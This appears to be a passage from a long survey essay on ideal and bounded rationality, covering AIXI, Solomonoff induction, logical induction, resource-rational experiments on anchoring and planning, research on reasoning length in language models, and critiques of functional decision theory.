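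It is less clear in what sense AIXI is ideal. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* proves that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter regarded this as a necessary condition for an optimal agent. But *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that every policy, even one that always takes the same action, is Pareto optimal in a class of environments this broad. For any policy, the class includes environments that reward following that policy and penalise departures from it.

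The case for ranking AIXI above that agent depends on the weights, which depend on the programming language. In the example of the ten 0s, another language might make the program that switches to 1s the shorter one. If the two lengths were swapped, the probability of another 0 would fall from 97 per cent to 3. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) replies that the choice of language matters only for short sequences, and that one can lengthen a short sequence by putting existing knowledge in front of it. Neth accepts that predictors based on different languages almost surely converge as they receive more data.

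An agent has less protection, because its acts affect what it observes. Suppose pressing button A always gives a reward of 0.1 and pressing button B in fact always gives 1, but the agent's prior assigns 99 per cent probability to an environment in which pressing B ends all rewards for ever. Pressing B then has an expected value of 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 a round, so the agent presses A. Because A gives 0.1 in both environments, the agent learns nothing about B and its probabilities never change. It may go on pressing A for ever, maximising expected utility throughout.

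### Ought implies can

Many philosophers hold that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody is obliged to do what they cannot do. Cummins, Poirier and Roth, in *Epistemological strata and the rules of right reason*, treat it as uncontroversial that people's capacities limit what we can require of them. Thorstad (2023), in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, argues that we cannot require people to reason in ways that are beyond them, just as we cannot require them to lift a five-ton boulder by hand.

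Bales's distinction suggests a reply, because nobody has to use a criterion of rightness as a decision procedure. Someone who is offered a bet on a remote digit of π can accept or decline, and one choice would turn out better. "Ought implies can" rules out requiring her to compute the digit before the offer lapses, but she is able to make the better choice. Likewise, the act AIXI would choose in a given situation is one of the agent's options, and a trivial program could output it. But no program can output AIXI's choice in *every* situation. An uncomputable standard can therefore apply to individual acts, but no program could be obliged to meet it in every situation. Bounded optimality avoids this difficulty because it compares only programs that the machine can run.

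This reply uses a weak sense of "can". In this sense, a burglar who doesn't know the combination to a safe can open it, because he is able to turn the dial to the right numbers, though he would need luck to pick them. Objective rightness allows for this because it doesn't depend on what agents know. The requirement to be certain of logical truths is harder to defend in this way, because the usual formula for subjective rightness also relies on it, and subjective rightness is supposed to depend on the agent's own information.

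Jennifer Carr gives a more general defence of ideals in *Why Ideal Epistemology?* (2022). She adopts an account of "ought" from linguistics, on which people ought to do whatever is best among the possibilities that remain once we hold certain circumstances fixed. Suppose Kerry's library books are due at six o'clock, and at 5.40 she is an hour away. She ought to return them by six, but given that she will be late, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements are true because only the second holds her lateness fixed. Similarly, people ought never to forget evidence, but someone who has forgotten some ought to hold beliefs that fit what she remembers. We get the standard of ideal rationality by holding no mental limitations fixed. It applies to human beings even though they always fall short of it, just as library rules apply to people with overdue books.

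Carr also argues that standards for limited thinkers are partly arbitrary. We excuse people for slow calculation and poor memory, but not for prejudice or overrating their own driving. She doubts that a principled line separates the two groups, since many of the faults we don't excuse are just as universal, and people can improve their memory and calculation too. Communities also need shared rules of reasoning so that their members can trust one another, she says, and several sets of rules might serve equally well. She concludes that only the ideal standard does not depend on convention or shift with context.

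Thorstad replies that the argument about shared rules assumes that the purpose of calling beliefs rational is to coordinate a community. A theory of limited rationality could instead hold that each person should think in whatever way would make her own beliefs most accurate. This standard doesn't depend on convention, but how she should think still depends on which limits we treat as fixed. The same problem arose in defining a bounded optimal program, which requires deciding what counts as part of the machine and what counts as part of the program.

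Thorstad is inclined to think there is only one kind of rationality, which takes human limits into account, but he leaves room for a separate ideal standard. In *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (2022), he judges deliberation and acts separately, as Ord did, so a limited agent's rational deliberation can lead to an irrational act.

### Getting closer to the ideal

An ideal that nobody can reach might still be worth approaching. The philosopher Lyle Zynda compared coherent beliefs, which obey the laws of probability, to the specification for a cylindrical machine part. No machinist can make a perfect cylinder, but parts that are closer to one usually work better.

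Julia Staffel developed this idea in *Unsettled Thoughts*, arguing that less irrational degrees of belief are generally more accurate and guide action better. As Konek explains in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, Staffel showed that people with incoherent degrees of belief can always adjust them towards coherence in a way that is certain to make them more accurate. The adjustment also reduces how much they can be made to lose through bets they consider fair.

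Suppose a forecaster is 60 per cent confident that it will rain and 60 per cent confident that it won't. One can measure her inaccuracy by squaring the difference between each figure and the truth (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false) and adding the results. This gives 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether it rains or not. She would also pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it rains and 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it doesn't, so she would spend $1.20 on the two bets and collect exactly $1.

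| Confidence in rain and in no rain | Inaccuracy, rain or shine | Certain loss on the two bets |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 60% | 0.52 | $0.20 |
| 55% and 55% | 0.505 | $0.10 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.50 | none |

The guarantee covers only certain ways of becoming coherent. If the forecaster switched to 5 per cent for rain and 95 per cent for no rain, she would be perfectly coherent, but her inaccuracy would be 1.805 if it rained.

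The forecaster can find a good route because she can see that her two figures add up to more than 100 per cent. Finding one is harder with logical truths. Suppose she is 50 per cent confident in a complicated statement that is either a logical truth or a contradiction. She would become more accurate by raising her confidence if it is a logical truth and lowering it if it is a contradiction, but she would need a proof to know which it is. Staffel's result guarantees that an improvement exists but doesn't give a limited thinker a method for finding it.

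Solomonoff called his theory a "gold standard" for methods of prediction, but it gives even less direction. Sterkenburg observes that *any* computable method of prediction counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's, given a suitable programming language and limit on computing. Every such approximation also loses the guarantee of learning all computable patterns, which was the reason to admire the ideal. Neth adds that two computable approximations may disagree forever, because each can rule out a sequence that the other can learn. Defenders of the theory therefore can't answer objections to the choice of language by appealing to convergence and also answer the objection that nobody can compute the theory by appealing to approximation.

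The question has become topical because some researchers use Solomonoff's theory to explain why neural networks learn so well. Sterkenburg discusses a 2025 study by Mingard and colleagues, which found that certain networks are biased before training towards functions that a standard compression program can describe briefly. He thinks it is more useful to ask which kinds of data suit this bias than to treat it as a stand-in for Solomonoff's universal bias.

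Carr herself denies that the second-best way to think must be the one closest to the ideal. She imagines a mathematician who jumps from the axioms of arithmetic to the theorem that every whole number is the sum of four squares. An ideal reasoner could make this inference in one step. People who can't check such leaps do well to reject them, even though doing so takes them further from the ideal. The miners case is a similar example about acts, since rescuers who don't know where the men are should close gate 3, which rescuers who knew would never do.

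### Standards for limited reasoners

Other theorists have looked for standards that a computer can meet. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's degrees of belief as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and the reasoner sets its price each day. The traders are reasonably fast programs. The reasoner meets the standard if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A reasoner that went on pricing provable statements of a recognisable kind at 50 cents would fail, because a trader could keep buying them at a profit. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable reasoner can meet this standard and that its beliefs become coherent in the limit.

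These are standards for beliefs, and they do not easily turn into a standard for choices. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, explain that an agent cannot simply maximise expected utility with such probabilities, because this requires estimates of what would follow from acts it doesn't perform. They also give a case in which no agent, however powerful, could know all logical truths and still choose the best option. The agent can take a sure payment of 1/2 or a second option, which pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the sure payment and 0 otherwise. If the agent knew everything that follows from its own code, it would know which option it was going to choose, and the other option would then be better.

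Their own standard concerns an agent that faces a long series of choices. In each round, the agent picks an option, estimates its reward, and then observes the actual reward, which is between 0 and 1. The standard also uses a list of hypotheses, each a program that recommends an option in every round and promises a specific reward for taking it. The agent is rational if it meets two conditions.

1. It does not overestimate in the long run. As the number of rounds T grows, (1/T) × Σ (estimate − reward) ends up at or below zero, or approaches zero.
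2. It has good grounds for rejecting hypotheses. The agent rejects a hypothesis in a round if the hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate. If it does so infinitely often, it must also keep testing the hypothesis by following its recommendations. The hypothesis's record, which is the sum of (reward − promise) over the tests, must fall without limit in the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

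Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate the conditions with repeated choices between a sure payment and an option that pays 0 or 1, depending on a remote binary digit of π. They assume the agent cannot predict the digit better than chance, so the option is worth 1/2 on average. The sure payment could, for example, alternate between 0.3 and 0.6.

One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly that amount. Its record is always zero, so the agent can reject it only finitely often, and from some round on the agent's estimate must be at least the sure payment. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. It earns about 0.5 on average when the agent tests it, so its record improves and the agent can reject it only finitely often too. The same holds for promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. In the long run, the agent must estimate about 0.5 or more when the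 sure payment is 0.3, and at least 0.6 when it is 0.6. These estimates average at least about 0.55, and the first condition requires the agent to earn that much.

| Way of choosing | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Always take the sure payment | 0.45 |
| Always take the digit | 0.50 |
| Take the digit against 0.3 and the sure payment against 0.6 | 0.55 |
| Know every digit in advance | 0.725 |

Only the third way of choosing earns enough without knowing the digits, so the agent must follow it in all but a share of rounds that shrinks to zero. This theory supports the common-sense answer that a sure 0.6 is better than a reward that depends on an unpredictable digit, unlike the theory that Savage questioned.

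Like a criterion of rightness, the two conditions do not prescribe a method. Oesterheld and colleagues show that an agent can meet them by holding an auction in each round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its remaining wealth. The winner pays its bid, chooses the option and collects the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much lose their wealth, but each receives a small allowance so that it can eventually bid again. The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it judges. Except in trivial cases, an agent that keeps to a given time limit cannot meet the conditions for all hypotheses that keep to it. Similarly, Putnam's universal predictor could not be one of the computable methods.

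The same conditions lead the agent to take the guaranteed 1/2 in the case where the all-knowing agent failed, since the second option yields no reward whenever the agent chooses it. In a repeated version of Newcomb's problem, the agent learns to take one box. It learns from the rewards it receives and makes no claim about what it would have received by choosing differently, so it never compares the boxes as CDT does.

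All these guarantees concern the long run, so an agent could choose badly in the first billion rounds and still meet both conditions. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could specify how best to use ten hours of computing on any problem people might face, or what odds to accept on an unproved conjecture. Bounded optimality counts every mistake the program makes in its lifetime, but the best program is usually too hard to find. A programmer could implement the auction, but it doesn't specify how many rounds the agent will need before it chooses well.

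## Experiments on the efficient use of limited thought, 2015 to 2026

Bounded optimality began as a standard for designing programs, but psychologists have since used it to explain how people think. Experiments since the 1960s had shown that people's judgments break the laws of logic and probability in systematic ways. Some of these errors might be the price of saving time and effort. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, set out a method for investigating this possibility. It has five steps:

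1. Describe a problem that some part of the mind solves, and the ideal solution.
2. List the mental operations people might use to approximate that solution, what the operations cost, and how much a more accurate answer is worth.
3. Derive the strategy that best balances accuracy against cost.
4. Compare its predictions with what people do.
5. Revise the assumptions in steps 1 and 2 and start again, or stop if they are already realistic enough.

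In slightly simplified notation, the strategy in step 3 is

h* = the h in H for which E[u(result) | h] − E[cost | h] is greatest.

Here *H* is the set of strategies a person's brain can carry out, and *u(result)* is the utility of the judgment or decision a strategy leads to. The cost is the value of whatever else the person could have done with the same time and mental resources. Both expectations also depend on the person's situation and beliefs. Good's type II rationality subtracts the cost of thinking in the same way.

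Lieder and Griffiths think evolution, learning and development have already found good strategies for most decisions, so a person only has to carry one out. They do not assume that people solve this equation, since solving it would restart the regress of deciding how to decide. The equation is therefore a standard for judging the strategies that people use as decision procedures.

### Anchoring

In one experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the number of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. People then estimated the number of countries, and their estimates leaned towards the wheel's irrelevant number. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from an initial figure, or anchor, and adjust it too little.

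Stopping early can be efficient, however. Suppose someone's first guess about when a bus will leave is 8 minutes off, and each adjustment halves the remaining error. They lose 10 points for each minute of error in the final answer and 15 points for each adjustment, which takes half a second.

| Adjustments | Remaining error | Cost of error | Cost of time | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 minutes | 80 | 0 | 80 |
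| 1 | 4 minutes | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| 2 | 2 minutes | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| 3 | 1 minute | 10 | 45 | 55 |

The best strategy is to stop after two adjustments, which leaves the estimate 2 minutes too close to the anchor. If the penalty were only 5 points per minute of error, it would be best to stop after one adjustment.

Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested whether people respond to such costs. They recruited 30 people online and analysed the answers of the 24 who understood the task. Participants saw ten past departure times for a bus and the time a passenger reached the stop, then predicted when the passenger would leave. Each prediction could earn 100 points towards a cash bonus. Depending on the round, participants lost 30 points for every second they took, 10 points for every unit of error, both or neither. A second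 experiment, with usable data from 43 of 60 participants, supplied an anchor by first asking whether the passenger would leave before or after a particular time.

The researchers estimated how far people moved from their anchor towards the actual departure time:

| What cost points | Participants' own anchor | Supplied anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Neither time nor error | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| Error only | 57.8% | 44.4% |
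| Time only | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| Both | 42.5% | 32.0% |

As the theory predicts, people adjusted most when they were penalized only for errors and least when they were penalized only for taking time. Lieder and colleagues report that their model also did better than rival accounts, including Epley and Gilovich's view that people adjust only from anchors they generate themselves.

The percentages reflect more than bias. Nobody could know exactly when the bus would leave, so even a perfect forecaster would have overestimated short delays and underestimated long ones. The differences between conditions are better evidence, because the researchers varied the buses' punctuality independently of the costs. But they tested only two levels of each cost and, as they acknowledge, people may simply have switched between a fast way of estimating and a slow one.

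### Planning

Planning allows a closer test because experimenters can make the mental steps involved visible. A team supervised by Griffiths and Lieder published four such experiments in 2022. In the first, 95 people moved a cartoon spider three steps through a web, and each spot it landed on hid a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points. Before moving, they could click on spots to reveal the amounts, but each click meant a three-second wait. The clicks represented the mental steps of planning, and the wait represented the time and effort those steps take.

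The team treated choosing what to click as a separate decision problem, with over four billion possible states of knowledge, and computed the best strategy. Someone following that strategy mostly explores whichever route looks best so far and stops when one route is far enough ahead of the others. Participants clicked on a leading route 81.5 per cent of the time, compared with 51.7 per cent for random clicking. They earned 0.92 points a round less than the best use of the same number of clicks would have earned, and 4.94 more than random clicking would have.

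The researchers fitted each model to some of a person's clicks and used it to predict the rest. The optimal model made the best predictions overall, but its lead was small when they compared the models person by person. It was the best fit for 45 people, while some version of a simpler rule, "always explore the best-looking route", was the best fit for 41, and other models were the best fit for nine.

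Later experiments moved the large gains and losses. When these were at the ends of the routes and people could click anywhere, people were most likely to look there first. Over all four experiments, the optimal model beat the simpler rules in seven of eight settings. In one of the seven, a road-planning task, it did so only after the team added a bias towards looking at places in the order a traveller would reach them. Participants had shown this bias in the spider task too, even when it gave them no advantage. The team suggested that planning out of order takes people more mental effort.

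### Costs that fit the behaviour

One objection to that suggestion is that researchers can make almost any behaviour look efficient if they can add a cost whenever people depart from the best strategy. Several commentators on Lieder and Griffiths raised this worry, and two of them, Ma and Woodford, pointed out that researchers had no principled way of choosing the costs.

In the bus example, stopping after two adjustments is optimal if each adjustment costs between 10 and 20 points, and stopping after one is optimal if each costs between 20 and 40. A researcher who sees only where someone stopped can always find a cost that justifies it. But an experimenter can test that cost in another case. If it is between 10 and 20 points, the same person should make only one adjustment when a minute of error costs 5 points.

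Lieder and Griffiths reply that researchers must either have evidence for the costs they assume or test them later. Researchers tested the costs in the bus experiments by varying them, and in the planning experiments by predicting clicks they had not used to fit the model. The bias towards planning in order also appeared in a new task with new participants, so it was not just added to the model to fit one set of data. The bias could still be a bad habit rather than a response to a real cost.

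Lieder and Griffiths accept that poor performance may come from a poor strategy, limited resources or both, and that it is hard to tell which. They recommend assuming that the strategy is optimal and working out the resource limits from there. This makes research possible, but a model built on that assumption cannot prove that people are efficient. Lieder and Griffiths agree, and say such a model's successes show only that the assumption is useful.

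### Teaching language models when to stop

The resources used in thinking are easier to measure in language models. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Developers count its output in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each token takes time and money to produce. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes how such models could monitor their own reasoning and places this account in the tradition of resource-rational analysis.

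Reasoning models often reason for too long. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) reports tests in which six open models were probed for an answer at several points during their reasoning. The models averaged 71.78 per cent accuracy and 8,281 tokens of reasoning, and on average 64.3 per cent of the reasoning came after measured accuracy had peaked. By the end, accuracy had fallen between 5.64 and 13.40 percentage points below its peak, depending on the model. All six models date from 2025, so the figures may not hold for the leading models of late 2026. The peak is also visible only in hindsight, so a model that reasons past it may have had no sign that it should stop. Choosing the highest of several noisy measurements also exaggerates the peak.

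Developers have tried to train models to choose how much to reason. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) trained a small model to begin each response by choosing whether to answer at once, reason briefly or reason at length. On a standard set of mathematics problems outside its training data, this training cut the model's average response from 4,796 tokens to 2,811, while its accuracy fell from 79.6 to 78.2 per cent. Its brief responses were correct more often than its long ones, which suggests that it had learned to recognise easy problems. The delivery program saved time in the same way, by using a quick test for hard routes.

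*Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) compares several ways of shortening a model's reasoning. Two of them adapt its length to the problem. The last three columns of the table subtract a price for every 1,000 tokens, in percentage points of accuracy:

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens | Price 0.2 | Price 1 | Price 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.9% | 8,300 | 68.2 | 61.6 | 36.7 |
| Adaptive-Answer | 69.0% | 6,300 | 67.7 | 62.7 | 43.8 |
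| Format-Adaptive-Answer | 68.7% | 5,900 | 67.5 | 62.8 | 45.1 |
| Tight fixed limit | 66.9% | 5,400 | 65.8 | 61.5 | 45.3 |
| Normalized-Length | 64.8% | 4,600 | 63.9 | 60.2 | 46.4 |

The original model is best when tokens are cheap, an adaptive method at the middle price, and the shortest reasoning when tokens are expensive. A developer can measure accuracy and reasoning length, but choosing among these options also requires deciding how much accuracy is worth.

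Whether a token is well used also depends on what else the model could do with it. In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave models a single token budget for a series of problems, so tokens used on one problem left fewer for the rest. They trained the models to predict how much reasoning a problem would need and whether it was worth attempting, and then to divide the budget across the series. In mathematics, this training produced scores up to 417 per cent higher than the strongest other method they tested on the same underlying model.

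Simple rewards based on length can go wrong. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) describes experiments in which a reward for brevity at first shortened a model's reasoning without reducing its accuracy. Later the average length rose again, mainly because incorrect responses grew longer. A reward for longer reasoning did increase its length, but the later increases tended to come with more repetition. Allotting more tokens to harder problems was not a reliable solution either, because a problem's difficulty did not always indicate whether changing the length would improve accuracy.

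### Efficient strategies and correct choices

An experiment can show that people think efficiently without showing that they ought to. Lieder and Griffiths call their approach a "methodological device" and deny that they designed it as a new standard for judging people. In answer to critics, however, they also defend it as a norm, arguing that a resource-rational mind gets as much utility in the long run as its limits allow. The two positions are compatible because the equation can supply both hypotheses and a standard. But the norm rests on expected utility theory, and data about clicks or bus times cannot confirm it.

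The standard also applies to strategies rather than single choices. Davis and Marcus argued that people plainly make bad trade-offs between effort and accuracy in particular cases. Lieder and Griffiths replied that even a resource-rational person will sometimes act too impulsively and sometimes think too long, because the best strategy only has to do well on average. Their reply justifies the strategy, but an impulsive choice it produces may still be a mistake.

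The average also depends on which situations it includes. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that human memory may suit the problems people faced during evolution, such as finding their way and dealing with one another, at the expense of tasks like memorising a ten-digit number. If a strategy that was best for a person's ancestors serves her badly now, its history may explain why she uses it without giving her a reason to keep it.

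### Whether anything could find the best strategy

Lieder and Griffiths rely on evolution and learning to find strategies that people could not work out for themselves. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, object that this only moves the difficulty to evolution. In their formulation, evolution must take a set of situations, the available actions and the value of each action in each situation, and find a way of choosing that does well enough on average without requiring too much computation.

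They prove that this problem is NP-hard for resource-rational minds, like Cooper's problem of calculating probabilities in a belief network. The proof starts from a puzzle already known to be NP-hard, in which one must choose from a list of three-item groups so that the chosen groups contain every item exactly once. Rich and colleagues show how to translate any such puzzle quickly into a problem about finding an efficient mind. A fast general method for finding efficient minds would therefore solve the puzzle quickly too, so there is probably no such method. They argue that random mutation and selection do not avoid the problem, because a random search faces the same limits as other computation.

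By contrast, they prove that a mind that maximises expected utility by checking every possibility is easy to specify, because the instructions are short. But such a mind would take far too long to make most decisions, so the person, rather than evolution, would have to do the hard work.

Lieder and Griffiths allow that evolution and learning have limits, so they do not expect people's strategies to be perfect. People may also use further heuristics to choose among strategies. This makes their claim more modest, but Rich and colleagues require only a good enough strategy, and finding even that can be intractable. Another possible defence is that people only behave *as if* they had solved the problem. Van Rooij and Kwisthout examined five interpretations of "as if" in rational models of the mind and concluded that none avoids intractability, though they think rational explanations can meet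 the demand for tractability in another way.

If the usual assumption about NP-hard problems is true, the proof rules out a fast method that works in every possible case, but evolution had to deal only with the cases that arose. Rich and colleagues grant that the world may be "friendly" and mostly present problems whose solutions are easy to find. They add that somebody still has to show that it is and explain how this helps.

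The objection is weaker against the equation as a standard. A strategy may be the best a person's brain can carry out even if no process could reliably find it, just as there is a best chess program for a given computer although nobody can identify it. But if evolution and learning could not reliably find such strategies, there is less reason to expect people to use them.

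## The charge that functional decision theory confuses acts with procedures, 2015 to 2020

Lieder and Griffiths accepted that a good strategy can produce a bad choice. Functional decision theory (FDT) links strategy and choice more closely. It tells an agent to treat her decision as the output of a mathematical function, and to choose as if she were fixing that output everywhere the function is computed. The theory comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to keep highly capable AI systems in line with human interests. Its supporters argue mainly that agents who follow FDT will end up better off than agents who follow CDT or EDT. MacAskill objected that this argument concerns which procedure to use, while CDT and EDT are theories about which acts are right.

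### An ideal that nobody could run

FDT grew out of an attempt to define good decisions for machines. In the technical report *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014; extended version 2015), Soares and Fallenstein argued that programmers need such a definition before they can trust any shortcut. They looked for a process that would identify the best action open to an agent, given a description of the agent and its environment, but they did not expect anyone to run it. One candidate searches for proofs about what would result from each policy, and would need a solution to the halting problem to know whether a proof exists. They thought this "forgivable" because they meant the process to define what choosing the best policy is, and it was "not a practical algorithm". The process is therefore a criterion of rightness, even though they called their goal an idealized decision procedure.

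Their candidates were versions of updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in a 2009 blog post. Under UDT, as under Meacham's cohesive decision theory, an agent should follow the policy that looked best before she made any observation. UDT also treats her choice as the output of an algorithm that may be running elsewhere too. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) built a theory around this view of choice.

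### How FDT evaluates an option

When a CDT agent considers an option, she imagines changing her physical act and whatever it causes, and holds everything else fixed. An FDT agent imagines changing the output of her decision function and whatever depends on that output. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6,288 and 1,048. Neither affects the other, but it would be odd to imagine the sum coming to something else on one while remaining 7,336 on the other.

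Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, give a formula that in slightly simplified notation reads

FDT: EU(A) = Σ P(S | do(F = A)) × U(A, S).

Here *F* is the output of the agent's decision algorithm in her situation. The expression do(*F* = A) means that she supposes this output is A and adjusts everything that depends on it. CDT can use the same formula with her physical act in place of *F*. Levinstein and Soares sum up the difference as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action."

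Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 99 per cent of the time and makes her forecast by running the agent's own function or an accurate model of it. If the function's output were "one box", she would probably have predicted this and filled the opaque box, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000. If the output were "two boxes", she would probably have left it empty, so two-boxing is worth 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000. FDT therefore recommends taking one box.

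EDT gives the same advice, but FDT agrees with CDT in medical cases like Nozick's, because a gene does not depend on the output of anyone's decision function. FDT also recommends taking both boxes in some versions of Newcomb's problem. In one of these, 99 per cent of blue-eyed people take both boxes, and the predictor looks only at the agent's eyes. Levinstein and Soares say that a blue-eyed agent who knows this should take both boxes, since the forecast does not depend on her algorithm's output.

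Supporters of functional decision theory acknowledge that nobody has a general method for working out what would follow if a function gave a different output for the same input. A function gives only one output for a given input, so supposing a different one means supposing something mathematically false. There is also a dispute about when two physical processes run the same algorithm.

### The argument from utility

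Yudkowsky and Soares rest their case on how well the theory's followers do. They use a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts in the million if and only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 behind. With a 99 per cent reliable predictor, and an agent who takes both boxes if the million is missing, the figures are:

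| What the agent does if she sees the million | Expected amount before she looks | Amount she gets once she has seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the $1,000 | $990,010 | $1,000,000 |
| Takes both boxes | $11,000 | $1,001,000 |

Under CDT and EDT, an agent who sees the million should take both boxes. Under FDT, she should leave the $1,000, so agents who follow FDT nearly always find the million in the box.

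Yudkowsky and Soares then generalise. They think supporters of all three theories can agree that it would be great news to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, because she would get more of what she wants out of life. They find it strange to suppose that some other theory is nonetheless the correct one, and they invite readers to imagine "hiding decision theory textbooks from loved ones" in case they learn the correct theory and do worse. The argument runs roughly as follows:

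1. Agents who follow FDT get more utility than agents who follow CDT or EDT.
2. So people who care about someone should hope that she follows FDT.
3. The correct theory of rationality would not be one that people should hope their loved ones never learn.
4. So neither CDT nor EDT is the correct theory.

Sidgwick and Parfit would both have rejected the third step. Sidgwick thought it might be best to keep utilitarianism fairly quiet, and Parfit held that a theory can be true even if nobody ought to believe it. The second step is also weaker than it looks, because the news might be good only as a sign of the daughter's good fortune, just as hearing that she flies business class would be good news because it is a sign of wealth, not a cause of it. For Yudkowsky and Soares's argument to succeed, the daughter's theory must cause her good fortune, and the fact that it does must show that the choices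 she makes under it are correct.

### MacAskill's charge

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* collects the different things that Yudkowsky and Soares say about utility. MacAskill found at least six kinds of claim:

| What Yudkowsky and Soares say | What it measures |
|---|---|
| FDT agents achieve more utility than CDT and EDT agents | Results of using a procedure |
| The best agent does well on average if she faces a dilemma repeatedly | Results over a series of similar choices |
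| FDT agents achieve more utility "in expectation" | An expected value, with no statement of whose probabilities or at what time |
| Theories should compete on the utility they "tend to achieve in practice" | Results in the real world |
| FDT appears to do best in all "fair" problems | Results in a restricted class of cases |
| The right choice may bring low utility in the agent's actual situation | Results in situations she is not in |

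MacAskill thinks the first kind is the most common. It concerns which theory would produce the most utility over an agent's lifetime if she ran it, which is a question about decision procedures. An act then counts as right because it conforms to the best procedure. In Kagan's terms, this evaluates acts indirectly, as Hooker's rule-consequentialism does, whereas CDT and EDT evaluate them directly.

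Schwarz had already raised a related doubt in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), a published referee report that had recommended major revisions to the paper. He pointed out that whether FDT "outperforms" CDT depends on how one measures performance. Someone who already sees a million in the transparent box gets $1,000 more by following CDT. FDT's followers do better only if one also counts that they see the million more often. Schwarz thought it reasonable to count this, but noted that doing so changes the question to which decision rule an engineer should build into an agent to give it the most utility over its lifetime.

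### If the theories rank different things

MacAskill draws three main consequences, the first of which is that FDT is "not playing the same game as CDT or EDT", so it makes little sense to compare them as rivals. A theory of the best decision procedure and a theory of which acts are right could both be true, just as the advice to open with the king's pawn is compatible with the rule that checkmate wins.

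The second point is that the best procedure depends on the world. In a world where people burn followers of FDT at the stake, MacAskill would hope that his daughter followed any other theory. If she might have a gene that causes cancer, he would hope that she followed EDT. A reader objected to the gene example because, once the daughter is born, the theory she follows can't affect her genes. The objection seems right if the parent wants to know which theory would benefit her. MacAskill's hope makes sense only as a wish for good news, and the original argument about the daughter has the same weakness.

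FDT does adjust to many facts about the world, because the agent's beliefs are among its inputs. In one of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, a blackmailer can start a program that will publish a victim's secret, costing the victim $1,000,000, unless the victim pays her $1,000. She starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Suppose she wrongly expects payment from 0.09 per cent of those who would refuse. An agent disposed to refuse then loses $900 on average, while one disposed to pay always receives the demand and loses $1,000, so FDT recommends refusing. If the error rate were above 0.1 per cent, FDT would recommend paying.

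No set of beliefs will protect an agent whom others punish simply for using FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares call such a case unfair and restrict their claim to fair problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the dilemma at hand. They consider Newcomb's problem fair because the predictor responds to what people will choose, regardless of how they arrive at the choice. They admit that they cannot yet define fair problems. For instance, if someone punishes anyone who acts as a copy of an FDT agent does, the FDT agent always loses, even though the punishment depends on her behaviour.

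Schwarz objects that there is no neutral definition of a "fair" problem. A defender of CDT will say that Newcomb's problem is itself unfair, because the outcome depends partly on what is already in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. A defender of EDT will say that "depends" should mean evidential dependence, by which measure EDT often does better than FDT. Schwarz grants that on one reading FDT's followers do better over the long run in many fair problems, but he thinks that reading is tailored to FDT.

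He also gives a case in which nobody is trying to punish anyone. A man is deciding whether to have children, and knows that having them would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist unhappily than not at all. FDT therefore recommends that he have children, although this will make him miserable, while a follower of CDT in his position stays childless and content. The man's choice cannot affect his father's, so an engineer who wanted to give him a good life would not program him with FDT.

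MacAskill's third consequence is that the best procedure to run would resemble none of the three theories. He says he is glad not to run CDT, EDT or FDT, because considering every possible action and every state he finds at all credible would take years. He relies almost entirely on rough heuristics instead. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that the full calculation is intractable. They study ideal agents because they expect limited versions of them to have similar strengths and weaknesses. That hope is reasonable, but experience with other ideals shows that an agent does not always do better by moving closer to one.

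Schwarz adds that an engineer can also change what an agent wants. Take the prisoner's dilemma again, and suppose that the prisoners are identical and that one who alone stays silent gets ten years instead of eight. If each cares as much about the other's sentence as about her own, she will want the lowest total. Her silence lowers the total from ten years to two if her twin is also silent, and leaves it at ten if her twin confesses, so CDT recommends silence. MacIntosh had proposed the same kind of remedy for Gauthier's agents. Schwarz would build a CDT agent who cares about others. He accepts that it would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because such problems practically never arise in a world like ours.

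### MacAskill's alternative

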